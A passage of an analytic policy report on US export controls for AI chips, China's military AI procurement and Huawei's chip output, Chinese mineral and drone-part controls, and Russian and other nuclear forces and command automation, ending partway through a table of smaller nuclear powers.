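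Opponents reply that a buyer who cannot get the newest chips can use more of the older ones, at the price of a larger electricity bill. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. China's plants can make only a limited number of chips, and each imported chip adds to that supply. An American inspector cannot tell whether a chip in a Chinese data centre is serving a shopping site or an army laboratory. Even modest sales could supply the few chips that many military models need for training.

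Opponents of H200 sales have the stronger argument about quantity, at least while Chinese manufacturers sell every chip they can make, because the sales would then add to China's total computing power and take few customers from Huawei. The argument that sales keep China dependent on foreign chips is weaker because Beijing has been trying to replace those chips since long before 2022. Both claims are hard to test on the H200 because the licensed sales stopped within a year. People who agree about the quantities can still disagree about whether more Chinese computing power makes a catastrophe more likely.

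### The Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Congress first tried to limit these sales with the GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, but the White House opposed it, as Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports. The bill's final text of 7 December left it out, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the act.

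Its successor is the AI Overwatch Act. The House version, from the Republican Brian Mast, borrows a procedure from arms sales. The Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way.

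Banks and Warren took up the idea in the Senate with a blunter version, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If passed into law in December 2026, the ban would run until about June 2028. It might change nothing at first, because Trump has said repeatedly that he does not want China to have Blackwell chips. Its purpose is to stop him or his officials from offering the chips in a later trade deal. The Commerce Department would still decide on H200 sales.

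The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It would direct the department to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a means of tracking their location or of monitoring the owner's inventory. One way to check a location is to time a signal. A server at a known site sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip no further away than

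300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so an owner cannot hide moving it out of range unless someone has stolen the chip's secret key. This location check cannot show who is using the chip over the internet, and chips already sold may lack the necessary software.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became considerably weaker on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install Nvidia's location-tracking software.

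On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the two bills to the final defence bill. He was the last leader whose approval they needed. The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, was added with them. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the negotiations. The final text was still unpublished on 4 December, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days.

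### Who decides

The Commerce Department writes the chip rules and issues the licences, but it does not always choose the policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to issue its November 2026 rule on Chinese use of overseas data centres. Trump himself decided to sell H200s to China, with the support of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Sacks endorsed a post that attacked Mast's bill for limiting the president's authority over exports. Mast told Sacks he was free to advise Trump to sell the chips, but said he himself advised against it.

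The dispute therefore divides Republicans as much as it divides the two parties. Warren and Banks agree on China's access to chips but on very little else. By late 2026 the White House had become less hostile to new laws. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added language about overseas data centres to the Overwatch Act and that officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, without endorsing any of the three bills.

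Nvidia's influence explains some of the earlier reversals. It defeated the GAIN AI Act with White House help, and in September 2026 it and AMD asked the administration to get the Overwatch language removed from the defence bill. A scandal then broke over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer already facing allegations of diversion. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Nvidia kept White House support but lost much of its standing in Congress.

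All this makes American chip policy unusually open to change. A company's lobbying, a trade negotiation or a scandal has tightened or loosened it within weeks. A law would make it steadier, but only in the areas it covers. Military policy is also open to change, because fewer people decide it, mainly the president and the defence secretary, who have chosen to prioritise speed. The defence committees will have more say after 3 January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee and Adam Smith its House counterpart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Their committees will help decide how much money the new command gets and can question the officials who rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons.

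## China: a military that wants foreign chips and a supplier others depend on

China's armed forces want American AI chips, and American weapons makers need Chinese minerals. Both governments restrict these sales, and both have loosened or tightened the restrictions to win concessions in trade talks. China is weaker as a buyer than as a supplier, because it can make only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia but has almost no competitors in some minerals and magnets.

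### What the army means by "intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation brought tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatisation" links them through networks that collect and share data. "Intelligentisation" adds AI to sort the data, so that commanders can decide faster than the enemy and strike more precisely. The PLA is working on the last two stages at the same time.

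The PLA's main theory of victory is system destruction warfare, which means paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts its forces need to work together. The PLA wants AI to find the weak points. This plan carries the risk of entanglement that SIPRI describes, because Washington could mistake an attempt to blind American forces in the Pacific for the start of a nuclear strike.

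The PLA also has its own reason to want decision-support systems. China last fought a major war in 1979, and Chinese strategists worry that inexperienced officers would decide too slowly or poorly. They hope software can make up for this. But an officer whose superiors already distrust his judgment will find it hard to overrule a machine, so an army that adopts AI for this reason may be especially prone to automation bias.

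### Nine thousand requests

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its requests for proposals, the notices that invite companies to bid for work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA published them partly to attract commercial firms that had never worked for it. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests related to AI from a larger set. The model also translated them, and the researchers read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese.

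Many requests were for decision support. Some units wanted software to gather news, social media posts and business data from around the world and predict unrest or political tension. At least one wanted a tool to help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". Others wanted tools for finding and tracking targets, or for quickly passing a target's location from a sensor to a weapon. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

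If the PLA comes to rely on such predictions, the United States will have to consider how the PLA's software classifies American actions. A president might move an aircraft carrier to signal a warning, expecting people to understand it, but a program trained on past news might classify the move as preparation for an attack or fail to identify it as a warning. The PLA has also asked for systems to make and detect deepfakes, and a convincing fake could distort the predictions of a system that draws on public video.

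The requests about the sea matter for nuclear deterrence. The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, make three-dimensional images of small underwater objects, and map the ocean's temperature, salinity and background noise, all of which affect how sound travels. Sanchez found sonar processing the most promising method, though slow to improve. The PLA probably wants mainly to find the American attack submarines that would fight in a war over Taiwan, but the same tools would help it search for submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

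In related work by the same team, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes requests for drone swarms that can coordinate attacks and for large numbers of small, cheap drones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in September 2025. The parade showed that these vehicles exist but gave little evidence of how well they can navigate or choose targets by themselves.

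The requests show what units wanted, but the CSET researchers do not know which projects produced a working system or whether any troops use one. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas cheaply and expected a good share to fail. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and classified purchases are not included.

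The figure of 9,000 also includes some fairly ordinary computing, because CSET counted a document as related to AI if it might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or data collection. CSET does not say how many requests concerned submarines or swarms, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks. It also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check its reading of them. The study is good evidence of the PLA's interests but not of its strength.

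### Which military uses need advanced chips

Bresnick concludes that strict export controls would slow some of the PLA's plans and barely affect others. He notes that many applications of computer vision, such as recognising a tank in a camera image, do not necessarily require advanced chips. Combining data from many sensors, training and running large language models, and running decision-support systems need far more computing power.

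The PLA asks for American chips by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model how objects appear on radar-like and infrared sensors, using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2025 another request was for a server with H20s to run simulations. A year earlier, a unit had wanted time on a supercomputer whose owner could supply Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Bresnick found no sign that American companies were filling such orders and thinks other distributors probably were.

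Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the Chinese military does not need his company's chips and could not rely on them. These requests show that some units want Nvidia's chips anyway. As McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, the requests cannot show how much the PLA depends on those chips. Many other requests specify Chinese technology, and Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found that organisations linked to the PLA also sought and used Huawei's chips.

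The quantities are small as well. The larger of the two models that the laboratory wanted to use has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they occupy

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and sixteen can run eight copies of it. A smuggler can fit sixteen chips in a car, and export controls are unlikely to stop every purchase of that size. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train its V3 model in 2024, and leading American developers now use far more.

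The PLA can also benefit from American chips without owning any. DeepSeek trained leading models on Nvidia hardware and released them for anyone to download. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of PLA purchasing documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on these models. The requests that McFaul and Bresnick found include one for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles with a DeepSeek model and another for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions.

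McFaul and Bresnick's best argument for chip controls is that China's most capable models come from commercial companies, so anything that slows those companies eventually slows the PLA too. The effect is probably weaker than they suggest, because the PLA could also use a downloadable American model, and many military tasks do not need the newest model. The controls matter more for the race to build very powerful AI, which requires enormous numbers of chips.

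### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Bresnick reports that it will make only 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which will provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The 750,000 figure came from two insiders cited in March by RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. It covers only the 950PR, one version of Huawei's newest series, the Ascend 950. The 950PR costs 50,000 to 70,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $10,000).

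Epoch AI (2026) has published a more complete estimate, which adds up the chips that Huawei could make with each source of memory. It expects 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory, 320,000 of the faster 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. To compare these with Nvidia's output, Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s with the same calculating power. On paper a 950 is worth about half an H100 and a 910C about 0.8:

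(750,000 + 320,000) × 0.5 + 430,000 × 0.8 ≈ 880,000

Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, and Huawei's is just under 4 per cent of that. The 950PR alone would be equivalent to 375,000 H100s, or 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of American computing power, the 950PR's share is around 1 per cent of the American total. Bresnick's percentage is therefore about right for a single Huawei product compared with all its American rivals, but it understates Huawei's total output.

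Two other estimates are in the same range. McGuire (2025) calculated a middle case and a deliberately generous one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which measures output in units of Nvidia's recent B300 chip.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
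|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 750,000 of its newest chips | American competitors | under 1% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | equal to 62,000–160,000 B300s | United States | 1–2% |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million chips | Nvidia | under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Nvidia | under 4% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4–5% |

McGuire, Feith and Bresnick all favour strict controls, and a low number helps their case. But Epoch AI's figure is also low, and even the top of its uncertainty range gives Huawei only 6 per cent. China's total is somewhat higher than Huawei's, since Cambricon, Alibaba and others also design AI chips. The country also has chips from earlier years, including smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of the whole stock, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the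 true figure could be well above or below that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Replacements would have to come mainly from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's biggest maker of ordinary computer memory. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. But no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

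In October CXMT was preparing a small production run of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that 20 to 30 per cent of the chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix. At those rates CXMT gets roughly a third as many good chips from the same amount of silicon. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's total, which includes 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM. Without them, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8 to about 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

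The logic dies are a smaller problem, at least in quantity. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, makes them with older DUV machines because it cannot buy EUV ones. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month with its advanced methods in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does, and more of its chips have defects. JP Morgan estimated that turning a wafer into a finished Huawei chip takes about eight months, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

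Huawei tries to compensate by connecting many weaker chips. One of its planned systems links 8,192 chips, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72. This works well for some tasks, but chips at opposite ends of such a system communicate slowly, and the system uses a lot of electricity. Huawei has also moved up the release of its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960. The roadmap that McGuire used had it arriving in late 2027, but in September 2026 the company promised the first version for the beginning of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

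An earlier launch will not help Huawei much if it lacks the memory the chip needs. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028. If Chinese memory production then grew very quickly, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would still be less than Nvidia makes now, but far more than any army needs.

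### Why Beijing and Chinese companies want different chips

China's leaders decided more than ten years ago that dependence on foreign chips was a strategic weakness, and the government still spends tens of billions of dollars to reduce it. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, leads both the Communist Party's commission on science and technology and a smaller group on semiconductors. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that these posts let him approve mergers and direct research money to the technologies China lacks. The government has told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and chip plants to buy half their machines at home.

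Chinese AI companies have different incentives. A developer that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite software immediately and may fall behind its competitors. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei learns from its customers' problems and improves its products, but this benefit comes later and is shared by all its customers. Each company would therefore like the others to switch first.

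To get round this problem, officials have told AI developers to use Chinese chips for running finished models, which is easier, while considering foreign ones for advanced research. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after tests went well, partly because it works better with software written for Nvidia's chips. They also train models on American chips in data centres outside China. Another developer, Zhipu, has trained a model entirely on Chinese hardware.

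People disagree about why Beijing has sometimes refused American chips it could legally buy. McGuire thinks Beijing's rejection of the H20 in 2025 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Later events only partly support this. Washington did offer the better H200, but by June 2026 Beijing had not approved imports, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. If Beijing cared only about computing power, it would have bought as many as it could get. It seems willing to accept slower progress now to guarantee Huawei a market.

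No American decision on chips is likely to change this policy. Chinese leaders have seen the United States ban, permit and tax the same chip within a few months, so they have good reason not to rely on any promise of supply. Bresnick infers that new restrictions would do the United States little harm, because China is already trying as hard as it can to replace American chips. The Chinese government is probably close to the limit of what it can do through spending and planning, but companies may still be able to do more. A complete cut-off from American chips would force them to help make Huawei's products work.

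### The mineral controls

China's power as a supplier comes from raw materials and magnets. Gallium goes into radar and radio chips, germanium into infrared lenses, and antimony into ammunition and flame retardants. Rare earths such as neodymium and dysprosium are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and drones. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, as reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94 per cent of the strongest magnets.

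China used this power against Japan in 2010, when it restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute over islands. Its present controls began in August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rules, when it started requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. It added graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration extended its chip controls to memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also banned sales of any "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes.

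China imposed its most damaging controls in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs. It began to require licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Officials issued the licences slowly, and within weeks some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software to China, then lifted that restriction in July after Beijing agreed to speed up the licences.

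In October 2025 China went further and copied the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Beijing planned to refuse licences for foreign armed forces and to decide case by case on licences for making advanced chips or developing AI with military potential. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then agreed a truce with Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea at the end of the month. China suspended its October rules for a year before their main foreign provisions took effect, and later did the same with the ban on mineral exports to the United States.

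Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. China has extended them, but only into January 2027. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Introduced | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to September 2024 | Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
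| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use goods for American military users or purposes | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules, including foreign-made products, and controls on battery technology and industrial diamonds | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The wider trade truce also expires on the earlier date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and VOA (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, but relations have worsened since Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said that a new American rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres broke the leaders' understanding, and it warned of countermeasures. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20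 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The suspended controls will return unless Beijing extends the suspensions again.

The ban on military use is harder to enforce than a ban on a whole country. A magnet may pass through several companies before it reaches a weapon, and the Chinese seller often has only a customer's written promise about where it will end up. Traders can also evade China's controls by sending goods through other countries, much as they do with American chip controls. In the months after the December 2024 ban, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose steeply, although neither country mines much antimony.

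Even so, the controls worked as a bargaining tool in the 2025 trade war, where they helped make Washington back down. Bresnick believes fear of them also explains why the Trump administration softened its position on chips. If so, Beijing would have some influence over every American decision about AI hardware. The evidence for this explanation is mostly the timing, and Nvidia was lobbying for the same change.

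The United States is trying to end its dependence on China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to protect it from cheap Chinese exports. From 1 January 2027, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying rare-earth magnets and printed circuit boards from China. Under an executive order of July 2026, officials must stop granting waivers for materials unavailable elsewhere unless the contractor has an accepted plan for dealing with the problem.

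Defence companies say they cannot comply by the deadline and want it delayed. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026) replies that they have known about the problem since 2019 and chose not to invest. One of its two authors runs a firm that lobbies for American producers, but the dates support the complaint. Chinese law already forbids the sales, and if the deadline holds, American law will forbid the purchases too. The Pentagon will then have to find magnets elsewhere just as its new Autonomous Warfare Command starts looking for enormous numbers of drones.

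### Drone parts and the war in Ukraine

China has even more influence over small drones. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market for civilian drones, and Chinese factories supply most of the motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers that other manufacturers use. These parts are hard to replace in the quantities needed. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024, which required about six million motors, since a typical drone has four.

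Since September 2023 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for certain drones and parts, including some engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radios. They may not export a civilian drone if they know the buyer will use it in war. Beijing can also punish a single company. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, after Taiwan bought some of Skydio's drones. Skydio depended on China for batteries and had to ration them to one per drone for several months.

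Both armies in Ukraine depend on Chinese parts. China's export controls have made those parts slower and more expensive to get but have not stopped the supply, because buyers on both sides use intermediaries and many ordinary motors and cameras need no licence. Russia seems to have easier access. In May 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine and other European countries but not to Russia. Beijing replied that it strictly controls dual-use exports and has never supplied lethal weapons to either side. Two months later Reuters reported that Chinese engines, labelled as industrial refrigeration units in their shipping papers, were reaching a Russian manufacturer of long-range attack drones.

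Ukraine has responded by making more parts itself. In March 2025 one company delivered a thousand attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. But motors made in Ukraine still need magnets, and most of those come from China.

China's Commerce Ministry can change the list of controlled drone parts by publishing a notice, but Beijing is unlikely to cut off Russia. In July 2025 China's foreign minister reportedly told his European Union counterpart that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat. Stricter checks on sales to armed groups and their dealers would do much less harm to China's interests, and such groups might attack Chinese workers and ships abroad.

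## Russia, the smaller nuclear powers and the exporters of drones

Russia's chip plants are roughly twenty years behind TSMC's, and none of the world's leading AI models is Russian. But cutting Russia off from AI chips would do little to make it less dangerous, because nuclear missiles work with electronics from the last century and a drone can find its target with a processor that costs a few hundred dollars. Cutting off AI chips would also do little to reduce the smaller dangers posed by the six nuclear powers besides Russia, China and the United States, and by the countries that sell drones.

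### Russia's arsenal after New START

Russia has the world's largest stockpile of usable nuclear warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 4,400 in March 2026. Of these, an estimated 1,796 are on long-range missiles or at bomber bases, 810 are long-range warheads in storage, and 1,794 are for shorter-range weapons.

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Much of the treaty had already stopped working. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's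 participation in 2023. He later offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the Trump administration rejected the offer and wants a treaty that includes China. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders discussed the matter in Shenzhen in November without reaching a concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

Russia has indicated that it will stay within the old limits anyway. If it changed its mind, it could arm its bombers within days, but filling its submarines' missiles would take months and refitting its land-based missiles several years. Kristensen and Korda calculated in 2023 that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. On the 2026 figures, deploying everything in storage would add

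810 ÷ 1,796 ≈ 45 per cent

The extra warheads would probably matter less than the missing information, since Russia can already destroy any country. Under New START, each side told the other how many warheads and launchers it had deployed. Russia has sent no such data since September 2022, so American planners have to rely more on satellite pictures and guesses, which tend towards the worst case. The two presidents could resume the exchange of data without negotiating new limits.

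### What is automated in Russian nuclear command

Most of what outsiders know about Russian nuclear command comes from Soviet documents and the memoirs of people who built the system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs how the system was meant to work. In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. If radars or satellites detect missiles, the duty officer at the General Staff connects the country's leaders by a secure line. They can then send a "preliminary command", which switches on the channels for a launch order but does not launch anything. Soviet leaders expected to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch.

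Perimeter, the system behind stories of a Soviet "dead hand", is a backup for launching nuclear weapons if Russia's leaders are dead. Its rockets transmit launch orders directly to missile silos, bypassing every command post in between. Russia still maintains it, and Kristensen and colleagues report that a newer version, Sirena-M, recently replaced the older rockets. A reserve command post can use the system only if the leaders have already sent a preliminary command, nuclear weapons have exploded, and contact with both the leadership and the General Staff is lost.

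In the 1980s Soviet planners discussed a mode in which Perimeter's reserve post would launch automatically. Too few leaders supported the idea, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated this way. Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the crew at the post has. Perimeter may make a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

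Automation in early warning is more worrying. The Soviet system sorted alarms into categories such as "a single target" and "a massive launch", and it may have sent the gravest alarms to the General Staff before lower command centres had checked them. Russian doctrine now lists "reliable data" on a missile launch as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, which would mean launching on warning. Podvig doubts that Russia prefers this option, because its radars still give its leaders very little time.

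Russia may also have lost some of its ability to detect missile launches from space. Podvig wrote in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, that only one of the country's early-warning satellites appeared to be working in December 2025, although he later suggested that the others might not be dead. With fewer working satellites, Russia would find it harder to tell whether a radar alarm was false.

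SIPRI counts Russia among the states where one person can order nuclear use, but Kristensen and colleagues report that either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must co-sign Putin's order. Putin appoints both men, so it is uncertain how much protection this gives. There is no reliable evidence that Russia has put modern AI into any of these steps. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), Moscow has taken no clear official position on whether it might do so, though Russian experts broadly agree that people should make the decision.

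### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine mostly use AI to guide drones through the last few hundred metres of flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone then follows its image until impact. These drones are not autonomous weapons, since a person still chooses the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that needed about seven drones for each hit would then need fewer than two.

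At least one Russian drone seems to go further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. Inside was a small Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots and cameras. One common version, the Orin NX, performs up to 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of at most

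100 × 8 = 800

That is a sixth of 4,800, the threshold at which American controls on AI chips for China began. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, and it is unknown how often the V2U chooses correctly, but its parts are real and anyone can buy them.

The drone war has also reached Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine's AI-guided drones have damaged radars, bombers and early-warning aircraft, according to Su and colleagues. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows for nuclear use after mass drone attacks across its border and after any attack on critical military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response. Ukraine's attacks on the radars and bombers came close to meeting these conditions, yet Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, so its real threshold is evidently higher than the doctrine's wording suggests. But the attackers could not have been sure of that, and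 disabling a radar would be far more dangerous during a crisis between Russia and the United States.

### Ordinary electronics as a test of export controls

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned sales of most electronics to Russia, including cheap chips used in cars and household appliances. In 2023 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up a common high-priority list of the goods that Russian weapons makers need most. It now has 50 entries, each a six-digit customs code used worldwide. The top tier covers integrated circuits, such as processors and memory. Lower tiers include radio and navigation parts, bearings, optical equipment, and machines for making and testing electronics. A bank clerk can check an invoice against the list without any knowledge of weapons, but each code covers thousands of products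 with civilian uses.

Weapons recovered in Ukraine show how dependent Russia is on foreign parts. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems for its 2022 study *Silicon Lifeline* and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them American. By January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics had listed about 2,800 components, 72 per cent of them from companies based in the United States. Some of these parts may have been in Russian warehouses since before the war, so finding them does not prove that export controls failed.

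Trade data are better evidence. The Kyiv economists found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of goods on the list in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. This makes the controls look almost useless, but Russia was also paying more for each item. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for others. If that increase applied to all the imports in the Kyiv study, the quantity would have fallen to

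0.90 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.48

or about half its earlier level. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different years and suppliers, but it shows how far figures in dollars can mislead.

Most of the goods came through China and Hong Kong, with smaller flows through Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. Some never reached their declared destination. The Financial Times reported that in the first nine months of 2023 Türkiye recorded about $66 million of high-priority exports to Kazakhstan, while Kazakhstan recorded only about $6 million of such imports from Türkiye. Much of the difference probably went to Russia. Pressure on banks worked better than pressure on traders. When the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, many Chinese banks became reluctant to handle Russian payments, and China's exports of listed goods to Russia fell for several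 months.

Controls on ordinary electronics therefore made Russian weapons much more expensive, but a government at war will pay the higher price. Smugglers would find it harder to supply AI chips in the quantities needed to train a leading model, since few companies make them and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. But Russia's experience is the right comparison for controls on the chips that guide drones.

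### The six smaller nuclear powers

Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together have about a quarter as many usable warheads as Russia. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, assume that AI in nuclear command is for now mainly limited to tasks such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring. All nine nuclear powers keep these systems secret, so a state marked "none known" in the table may still have some.

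| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Known AI in or near nuclear command | Declared policy on human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 290 | None known | Promises human control |
| United Kingdom | about 225 | None known | Promises human control |
| India | about 190 | Reported in missile production and warship management, not in command | No official position |
| Pakistan | about 170 | None known | Endorsed human control in a 2024 declaration |
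| Israel | about 90 | None known | None; does not admit having the weapons |
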